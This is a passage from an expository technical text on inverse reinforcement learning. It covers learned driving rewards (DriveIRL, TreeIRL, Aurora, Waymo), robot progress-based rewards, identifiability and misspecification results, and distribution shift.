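The training recordings came from 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other vehicles. The hand-picked features still mattered a lot. When they left out the time to collision, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

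On 3,000 recorded scenes, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.1% with the safety filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula introduced earlier. DriveIRL's paths deviated about half as much from the human driver's as the formula's did, but its comfort score was lower. The paper did not compare DriveIRL with a planner trained by imitation.

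On the Strip, a safety driver was ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. The test was too short to show much about safety, since a car that needed an intervention because of its behaviour once every seven miles on average would still have more than a one in three chance of driving 6.9 miles without one.

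### TreeIRL and the value of the learned score

In many scenes, most of the candidate paths on DriveIRL's fixed list brake or accelerate too much, and the filter may remove the few good ones. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned score but replaces the list with a search for paths that suit the scene.

The search considers five values of jerk every half second for eight seconds, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. That is too many to try, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. Each round follows a path of steps that have scored well or rarely been tried, adds a new step, estimates how the rest of the drive would go, and updates the scores along that path. After 400 rounds, the learned score is used to pick the most human-like of the 100 most promising paths. The network that computes that score was trained on 1,360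 hours of expert driving.

The search uses its own hand-written reward, with ten terms for comfort, speed, collisions, clearance and stopping position. The penalty for running into a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s is 1,000 in one step, while the penalty for driving 10 m/s below the speed limit is about 1. Over the 16 steps the search looks ahead, no gain in speed could outweigh the crash penalty, so its exact size matters little here. The designers still set the trade-off between safety and progress by hand, and used the learned score to choose among paths that already do well on the hand-written reward.

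Tomov and colleagues tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. The planners controlled only the car's speed along its lane.

| Result on the road | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 116 | 64 | 88 | 268 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per uncomfortable event | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
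| Miles per report of driving too slowly | none reported | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134 |

Comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone is the fairest way to measure what the learned score adds, since both use the same search and written reward. With the learned score, the car went 2.3 times as far between safety takeovers and 1.7 times as far between uncomfortable events. These ratios are based on only 15 takeovers for each planner.

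TreeIRL needed a safety takeover every 18 miles, about a twelfth as often as DriveIRL. The paper's claim that it was close to two orders of magnitude safer holds only for failures to keep a safe distance, which DriveIRL had every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never had in 268. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement, and reruns in simulation showed that many had not been needed to prevent a crash. Even so, TreeIRL is a long way from driving without anyone at the wheel.

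The differences had been much smaller in simulation. On 7,051 nuPlan scenes, TreeIRL, tree search alone and both versions of DriveIRL caused a collision in about 1% of scenes, compared with 2% for the car-following formula and 5% for PBP, a planner trained by imitation. On 134 scenes where another vehicle cut in sharply, the rates were 34% for DriveIRL, 31% for tree search alone, 19% for TreeIRL and 16% for DriveIRL with its filter. DriveIRL with its filter braked so abruptly that it had the lowest comfort score of the four.

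The researchers also built their own version of Gigaflow, the self-play system, because Apple had not released the code. Their version left the drivable area in 11% of scenes, but this reflects the difficulty of reproducing Gigaflow more than the quality of the original. They dropped PBP, the formula, and their Gigaflow copy before the road tests. The evidence for TreeIRL's advantage over plain imitation therefore comes only from simulation, with replayed traffic that could not react.

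### What driving companies disclose

Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, has given the clearest public account of an inferred reward in a commercial system. In *AI Alignment*, Drew Bagnell (2024) explains that the company's software proposes many manoeuvres and ranks them by reward many times a second. The reward is learned so that the driving of human experts is the most probable. Bagnell names the maximum-entropy method as a foundation of the system. He had worked on that method and on maximum margin planning.

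Aurora supplements the learned reward with rules written by engineers, called "invariants", which the software must always satisfy. One example is stopping at red lights. Aurora explains that writing such rules means it doesn't have to hope the system will learn the Texas traffic code accurately. Bagnell adds that experts may never have met a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, so their recordings may be missing or misleading where they matter most. For rare situations like this, Aurora also asks people to label virtual tests. The company has since advertised for an engineer to develop planning models that use both imitation and reinforcement learning, in *Machine Learning Engineering TL, Behavior Planning*. In the summer of 2026 it was preparing to run lorries without a driver or observer in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous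 trucks*.

Motional has replaced DriveIRL with a planner that keeps its structure. *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) describes how a neural network proposes paths, an optimiser adds more, and a learned ranker trained for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving ranks them. The planner then trains by reinforcement learning on explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Hand-written reward terms have thus returned at the training stage, partly because a planner trained only on recordings drifts into situations that the recordings lack.

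Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reveals less about its reward. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. A separate AI model, the Critic, evaluates the driving and gives feedback for training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that engineers tune the Critic to catch problems with safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. On the road, another system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Neither post lists the reward's terms or weights, or explains how much human demonstrations, human ratings and written rules each shape the Critic. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars now produce far more data than human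 drivers do.

Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver, or ReD, with researchers at TU Delft as a model of how a careful, competent person avoids a crash. It simulates the driver's changing beliefs about what others will do and picks a response, such as braking or swerving, on the theory that people act to minimise surprise. Waymo uses ReD as a benchmark to judge whether its own car avoids collisions as well as such a person would. This partly fills the need for a test of good driving, but Waymo does not describe ReD as a reward or as part of the car's planner.

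The British company Wayve uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into the car's movements. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued that combining such a network with a rule-based system often gives "the worst of both worlds". The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu compares the approach to Tesla's and reported in 2026 that Wayve would supply robotaxis made by Stellantis for Uber's network. A Wayve job advertisement seeks a scientist to design and improve reward models for training and evaluation, so the company is at least working on them, though the advertisement does not show what runs in its cars.

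Nvidia publishes more because it wants other companies to build on its models. Its Alpamayo-R1 produces written reasoning along with driving actions. It first learned from 80,000 hours of recorded driving, then trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, its rewards include one from a learned model that grades the reasoning, one from simple rules that check whether the actions follow from the reasoning, and one for copying the recorded actions closely. Nvidia has also released software for training such models in a simulator where traffic responds to them. The software comes with default reward functions, according to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

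Most of these companies combine learned driving with hand-written checks. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports the same pattern across the field, with learned methods often choosing the manoeuvre and conventional ones acting as a safety layer.

### Estimating a robot's progress from video

Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate from a robot's camera images how much of a task is done. The increase in that estimate from one moment to the next can then serve as a reward for tasks such as folding laundry, where there is no list of road segments or safe paths to score.

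Demonstrations supply the training labels with almost no extra work if a frame halfway through a successful recording counts as 50% progress. But people work at different speeds. If one person flattens a shirt in 20 seconds and takes another 40 to fold it, the flat shirt is labelled 33% complete. If someone else takes 60 seconds to flatten it and 40 to fold it, the same flat shirt is labelled 60% complete. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing the task into named stages, so that the same stage always covers the same range of progress.

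The robot learned to fold a T-shirt by copying demonstrations, without any reinforcement learning. Its training used the learned reward's estimates to give more weight to the parts of the demonstrations that moved the task forward. The robot then succeeded in 83% of attempts when the shirt started flat and 67% when it started crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary behaviour cloning.

A network trained only on successful recordings may also never learn that progress can fall. *ReWiND* (2025) creates artificial failures by playing part of a recording forwards and then backwards, as if the robot had picked up a cup and put it back. Rewards from the resulting model improved a real two-armed robot's performance on new tasks about fivefold, without new demonstrations.

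General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text, can estimate a robot's progress on a task without any robot training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that a model shown frames in their original order tends to give steadily rising estimates, even if the robot makes no progress. A robot rewarded this way could score highly by moving its arm aimlessly until time ran out. Ma, Hejna and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames, which forced the model to judge each image by its content, and obtained useful estimates on more than 300 real-world tasks. Shuffling doesn't help when the result of the robot's actions isn't visible in the images.

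For its model π\*0.6 (2025), the company Physical Intelligence has people, rather than an automatic judge, label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is written by hand and gives −1 for each step before the last, then 0 for a success or a large penalty for a failure. The robot learns from its recordings to predict the return, which for a task going well is roughly minus the number of steps left.

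Suppose the network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts only 120. The robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, so that stretch was 30 steps better than expected. Training marks such stretches as good and worse ones as bad, and in use the robot is asked for good behaviour. The data includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who took over when it went wrong. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, this method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method still needed people to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

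### Inferred rewards and copied behaviour

| System | What it learned from recordings of people | What people wrote or judged | Inferred reward or copied behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | A reward for every road segment | Road features | Inferred reward |
| DriveIRL and TreeIRL | A score for candidate paths | Features, safety filter or search reward | Inferred reward |
| Aurora | A ranking of manoeuvres | Invariants, labels for virtual tests | Inferred reward |
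| PBP | Paths | Nothing comparable | Copied behaviour |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Actions and reasoning | Rules for consistency | Copied behaviour, partly through a reward |
| SARM | Progress and actions | Names of stages | Inferred reward, used to select what to copy |
| ReWiND | Progress | Task descriptions | Inferred reward |
| π\*0.6 | Actions | Success labels, cost of time | Copied behaviour, improved with a written reward |
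| Waymo and Wayve | Driving, by means only partly public | Waymo: checks on proposed paths | Not public |

Google's reward works for any destination, which is the kind of reuse Abbeel and Ng meant when they called a reward transferable. The score in DriveIRL and TreeIRL depends more on the system around it, because it learns to pick the most human-like path from a particular set of candidates. Tomov and colleagues turned the score off while tuning their search because they would have had to retrain it for each new version of the search.

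## Why demonstrations do not settle what the demonstrator wants

Different reward functions can fit every recorded choice equally well and still predict different next choices. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes using an inferred reward to imitate people from using it to find out what they want. A reward that is wrong about the demonstrator's motives can still be used for imitation if it helps the machine copy the demonstrator's behaviour, but it fails to show what the demonstrator wants even if it reproduces that behaviour perfectly.

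### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy. But the noisy-choice model rules out this reward for most drivers, because it predicts that a driver with nothing to gain would choose at random.

Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best, and a noisy driver's choices reveal the reward's size only if the researcher knows how reliably that driver chooses. For example, a driver who overtakes on seven mornings out of ten might gain 0.85 from overtaking and choose with ordinary reliability, or gain 1.7 and choose half as reliably.

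Demonstrations also cannot show whether the demonstrator's reward includes a shaping reward of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change the optimal policy, because such a reward adds the same total to every drive from a given starting point.

Demonstrations do not determine the weight of a feature that never varied. Suppose every route to a station crosses exactly one toll bridge. The toll then adds the same amount to the return of every route, so it cancels out of the maximum-entropy formula. The training gradient for the toll weight is the driver's average number of tolls minus the model's, or 1 − 1 = 0. Training therefore leaves the weight at its initial value, and any error in it shows up only in a city with a toll-free route.

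*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function. It covers rewards that depend on where an action leads. For example, if a turn leads to a clear road half the time and to a queue half the time, only the average reward for the turn affects the driver's choice, so rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes produce the same behaviour as 2 and 2. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be any number without changing behaviour.

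### A junction before and after roadworks

At a junction, a left turn leads to street B and a right turn to street C. The driver cares only about which street they take. Their reward is 0 for leaving B at the far end and 1 for leaving C, and rewards are not discounted. The driver turns right. An algorithm then learns a reward of 0 for turning left, 5 for turning right, 0 for leaving B and −4 for leaving C. Later, roadworks change the junction so that a left turn leads to C and a right turn to B.

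| Drive | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Before: left, then B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Before: right, then C | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| After: left, then C | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| After: right, then B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The learned reward gives both drives exactly the right return before the roadworks, but afterwards it sends the car down the much worse street.

The learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping reward with a potential of 5 on street C. Shaping by itself would not have caused a problem after the roadworks if the algorithm had given the bonus of 5 for entering C, because a left turn would then have earned 5 − 4 = 1. Instead, the algorithm gave the bonus for turning right. Turning right and entering C always happened together in the recordings, so the recordings fit both versions equally well.

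Skalse and colleagues proved a general form of this result. Whatever value we choose for each action whose consequences have changed, some reward fits all of the original behaviour and gives those actions exactly the chosen values, on average, in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. An engineer can remove this freedom by making the reward depend only on the current state, as Fu and colleagues did for their maze, but such a reward cannot include a penalty for the turn itself.

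### Watching the same driver in two environments

For a noisy demonstrator, Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given policy. They used rewards that depend on the state *s* and action *a*. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Exactly one reward then fits the policy and makes *v* the value of each state:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × average of *v*(*s*′)

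Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, λ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are and *s*′ is the next state. The lorry example had 2,000 states and four actions, so it has 8,000 rewards, one for each action in each state. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only three are independent, and a complete record of the driver's habits gives only 6,000 independent numbers. The other 2,000 numbers needed to determine the rewards are the values of *v*, one for each state, which can be chosen freely.

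Cao and colleagues also proved that a second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. If two demonstrators share a reward but face sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are different enough unless one shaping reward in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

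The junction shows how the second environment helps. Let *x* be how much better a right turn is than a left turn, ignoring where they lead, and let *y* be how much better C is than B. Suppose the driver turns right 73% of the time before the roadworks and left 73% of the time afterwards. With λ at 1, each figure implies that the favoured drive is better by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. So

before: *x* + *y* = 1

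after: *y* − *x* = 1

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The learned reward, with *x* = 5 and *y* = −4, fits the first equation but not the second. We could still add a constant to both turns or to both streets without affecting any choice here.

The two environments have to differ enough that small measurement errors don't cause large errors in the result. Suppose that after milder roadworks each turn still leads to its old street nine times in ten. The second equation becomes *x* + 0.8*y* = 0.8, and subtracting it from the first leaves 0.2*y* = 0.2. An error of 0.1 in one measured advantage now changes *y* by 0.5, compared with 0.05 when the exits swapped completely. Cao and colleagues give the same warning in general terms, since researchers always have to estimate policies from limited data.

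*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to two experts in the same environment who differ only in how much they discount the future. In practice, a researcher would have to find two such people, know that they want the same thing, and know each person's discount factor.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

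Ambiguity about the reward does not matter if the same action is best under every reward that fits the demonstration. The driver who overtook the lorry travelling at 15 metres per second showed that the penalty for a lane change is less than 1.5. Behind a lorry doing only 10 metres per second, staying put returns 4, while overtaking returns at least 9 minus the penalty for two lane changes. That is more than 6 for any penalty below 1.5, so the car should overtake even if the exact penalty is unknown.

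Skalse and colleagues found that, given unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator, most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. This explains how a planner like DriveIRL can work without identifying the demonstrator's exact reward, as long as the car drives in traffic like the traffic in its recordings.

### Separating values from mistakes

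All of these results assume that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. Four of them fit the driver who overtook the lorry:

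| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Progress, with few short gaps and lane changes | Picks the best drive |
| The exact opposite | Picks the worst drive |
| To do whatever they in fact do at each moment | Picks the best immediate action |
| Nothing | Drives the same way whatever the reward |

More recordings do not settle what a driver wants. Someone who wants the opposite of what a competent driver wants, and always picks the worst drive by their own standards, behaves exactly like the competent driver at every junction in every city. Recordings from a second environment therefore cannot distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the rule that turns a reward into behaviour).

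A machine that knows nothing about the planner also cannot guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Suppose streets B and C could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. A car that always turns right could lose 2, if the street it takes is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A car that tosses a coin could lose 1 on average, and no other policy has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

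Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be used to generate it, so the program describing them cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two rows of the table come close to this minimum, because each is little more than a copy of the behaviour. A description of what the driver really wants and where the driver goes wrong is longer because it contains extra information. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't rule out a driver who wants the opposite.

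Part of this argument is informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They argue that the result holds in any "reasonable" language, but nobody has defined that term. Another reply is that human biases are a sensible use of limited brainpower in the environment where people evolved, which would make the planner predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that predicting it this way seems extremely hard in practice, and that the reply wrongly assumes people share evolution's goals.

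The most practical reply is to make assumptions about people and accept that they are assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend this themselves, noting that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. For example, hardly anyone would conclude that a driver who clipped a wall had wanted to hit it. A driver's remark, such as "I misjudged that gap", is another kind of evidence, but a machine still has to assume that such remarks are usually sincere. Engineers can therefore learn a useful driving reward despite the theorem, but part of that reward comes from their assumptions about drivers rather than from the recordings.

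### Small errors in the model of the demonstrator

Most algorithms assume that people choose well, apart from random errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how accurate such an assumption has to be. It calls a model of how people choose robust to a given error if, despite that error, every reward an algorithm could learn using the model is within a distance ε of the true reward.

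Skalse and Abate compare two rewards by removing everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies, including shaping, scaling both rewards to the same size, and then measuring the distance between them. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading, because a reward and its double can be far apart even though they rank policies identically, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though their rankings are reversed.

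"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" concludes that very mild errors in the model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A calculation with the noisy-choice model suggests one reason. The model takes the difference in reward between two options to be the natural log of the odds of choosing one over the other. If a driver drifts onto the verge once in 10,000 decisions, the model infers that staying on the road is worth log(9,999), or 9.2, more than drifting. If the driver drifts once in a million decisions, the difference is 13.8. The inferred penalty for drifting is 50% larger in the second case, although the behavior differs in fewer than one decision in 10,000. People also usually drift because their attention lapses, which the model would wrongly treat as a weaker preference for staying on the road.

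Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause even larger errors. Suppose the driver discounts by 1% per step and the engineer assumes no discounting. At the original junction, a reward of −500 for turning right and 501 for leaving street C adds up to 1 without discounting, so the driver's right turn looks better. With the driver's discount factor of 0.99, the same reward is worth −500 + 0.99 × 501 = −4.01, so turning left looks better.

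An algorithm biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to choose such numbers. Skalse and Abate's definition covers the worst case, in which the algorithm may return any reward that fits. It also lets a researcher narrow the possible rewards in advance, for example to weighted sums of a few features, which leaves less room for error.

A researcher can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. A driver may stay behind a lorry because a bend hides the outer lane. If the car's roof sensor recorded the lane as empty, the algorithm will infer that the driver dislikes overtaking. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

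*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce such errors: adding known human biases to the model by hand and learning the model from data. Skalse thinks some error will always remain, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

### Teachers behave differently from experts

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human's best strategy may be to give up some reward early if that helps the robot earn more later. At the junction, a driver could loop round and enter street C by a left turn from the other side. This takes longer than the usual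 route, but it shows the robot that the driver cares about reaching street C and not about the turn.

In one experiment, a human steered a simulated robot around a grid in which some areas were better than others, and the robot then had to navigate on its own from a random starting point. An expert acting alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When the human chose a path to teach the robot, it inferred a reward much closer to the true one.

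*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested the idea on a cooking task in which the robot had to work out which recipe the human wanted. The human either taught the robot or behaved like an expert working alone, with or without random errors. The table averages results over the four models of the human that the robot could use.

| Human's behaviour | Correct recipe |
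|---|---|
| Teaching, without errors | 94% |
| Teaching, with errors | 91% |
| Lone expert, without errors | 70% |
| Lone expert, with errors | 41% |

The robot's model of the human mattered less, with average success rates between 66% and 77%. But when the robot mistook a perfect teacher for an error-prone expert acting alone, success fell from 100% to 75%.

Real people may find it hard to teach this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task, so an ordinary good demonstration may be easier to give with a complicated robot.

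### Learning from ranked mistakes

If the demonstrations are poor, a person can rank them from worst to best. Suppose three commutes contain six, four and two dangerously short gaps, and the person ranks the one with two as best. A car that matched the average commute would leave four short gaps. A reward that fits the ranking penalises short gaps, and a car that maximises it will try to leave none, which is better than any of the demonstrations.

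*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced a method of this kind, called T-REX. On Atari video games, it significantly outperformed the demonstrator and did better than leading methods for cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. It still worked with a modest number of ranking errors. It also worked without human rankings when the demonstrations came from a program that was gradually learning the task, with later attempts ranked as better.

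The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the second of two drives is exp(*G*₂) / (exp(*G*₁) + exp(*G*₂)), where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the drives' returns. Under this formula, inconsistent answers are more informative than perfectly consistent ones, because they reveal how much the returns differ and not only which is higher. If people prefer one drive 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1, and if they prefer it 99% of the time, its return is higher by 4.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons of short clips determine the reward of everything that can happen, provided that people err exactly as the formula assumes.

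A handful of ranked drives can fit more than one reward function. If the higher-ranked commutes were also slower, a reward for driving slowly explains the ranking just as well as a penalty on short gaps between cars. A car given the reward for driving slowly would score highest by staying parked.

### Choosing informative environments

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the result about two environments into a procedure for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a driving simulator can change the road conditions instantly, but a person still has to drive to provide each demonstration.

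Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much information each environment could add, relative to the information already collected, and selects the one with the largest gain for the next demonstration. Suppose the demonstrations so far contain 10 units of information about one weight and 0.5 about another. An environment that offers 2 units about the first weight has a gain of 2/10 = 0.2. One that offers 1 unit about the second has a gain of 1/0.5 = 2, so the algorithm picks that environment.

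The researchers tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from simulated experts, then measured its largest shortfall in return across 1,000 environments not used in training. In one set of tests, the ten training environments were about equally different from one another. In the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

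| Method | Shortfall × 100, evenly varied training | Shortfall × 100, unevenly varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Informative environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each in turn, then informative ones | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing carefully helped most when the training environments varied unevenly. The bottom two rows are relevant to Abbeel and Ng's claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. A reward inferred from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than copied actions, and rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

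In a second test, with 100 random mazes, an algorithm that chose informative mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. These were informative because an expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same.

These were small problems with known features, and the algorithm was given the experts' error rate. Villin and colleagues also proved that an expert's departure from the assumed model adds a proportional error. This result is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, but it concerns lost performance rather than errors in the reward, and it holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features.

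### Asking about neglected features

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or whether the person was too busy to attend to it. In their model, the probability of a movement is proportional to

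exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the movement's total for a feature, θ is how much the person cares about the feature and β is how much attention they paid to it. Demonstrations depend only on the product βθ, which is zero if either factor is zero.

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the cup stays nearly upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop ranges widely, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. The robot compares each feature's spread with its spread among simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to it. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. Training treats these new demonstrations mainly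 as evidence about that feature.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot arm and scored each learned reward by the true quality of the movements it selected, on a scale from the worst to the best available.

| What people received before demonstrating again | Average change in score |
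|---|---|
| An explanation naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A demonstration of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |

The differences are statistically clear but only about 4% of the scale. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The special weighting also applied only when people had received an explanation, so the conditions differed in more than wording. Still, showing people the robot's mistakes did no better than giving them no guidance.

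### Using language to ignore irrelevant features

An instruction can rule out many rewards at once. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) paired each demonstration with a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop". Its robot's state consisted of 19 numbers, including the positions of the robot's hand, a person, a laptop and a table. A language model marked the numbers that mattered for the instruction.

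During training, Hwang and colleagues randomly changed each number that these marks implied was irrelevant, and penalised the network if its reward changed. If raising the table changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.6, for instance, the penalty is 0.6 times a weight that the researchers chose. The network can still use the table's height if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters. Deleting the supposedly irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a single mistake by the language model would then remove something important.

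In simulation, a network that received the same instructions without the marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. When they used the learned rewards to choose movements for new preferences, the marks reduced the shortfall from the best available movement by 44.8%, and perfect marks reduced it by 59.4%.

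People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model can compare their demonstration with the shortest path and suggest what they were avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. However, the test covered only six simple preferences, each about one object, and two experts gave all the real demonstrations. Ordinary users with more complicated wishes could be harder to interpret.

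### Averaging over every compatible reward

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to act when no further information is available. An optimistic method picks any reward compatible with the demonstrations and treats it as the right one, as the algorithm at the junction did. A pessimistic method minimises the largest possible loss, which can make it too cautious and hard to compute. The paper's own method averages all the compatible rewards within certain limits and finds the best policy for that average.

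Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method can treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Instead of limiting rewards, they limited the values of states and the advantages of actions, which treats all policies equally.

For a demonstrator who never errs, the average is then 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in every state the demonstrator visited. For a noisy demonstrator, it is log π(*a*|*s*), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s*. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward when λ is 1 and *v* is zero everywhere. A computer can calculate it directly from the recordings, and a policy that is optimal for it in the original environment is also optimal there under the true reward.

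In a new environment, the averaged reward mostly makes the machine repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on 10-by-10 grids where they had reversed the controls, so that the action for "left" moved the program right. The resulting policies replayed the recorded actions as far as possible. At the junction, if the driver turned right 73% of the time, the averaged reward is −0.31 for turning right, −1.31 for turning left and 0 for leaving either street. With this reward, the car still turns right into street B after the roadworks.

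## When the road or the task differs from the demonstrations

The roadworks at the junction are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those a machine meets in use. Researchers use the term for two failures with different causes. A policy that copies a driver can drift into situations the driver never got into, even if the road has not changed. A machine that maximises a learned reward can fail because the reward is too high for something missing from the data, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, and the machine moves towards it.

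### Good drivers rarely show how to recover

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and output one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, because collecting enough real ones was impractical. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

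Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving instead. But he foresaw that the training examples would also have to show how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a good driver seldom needs to do.

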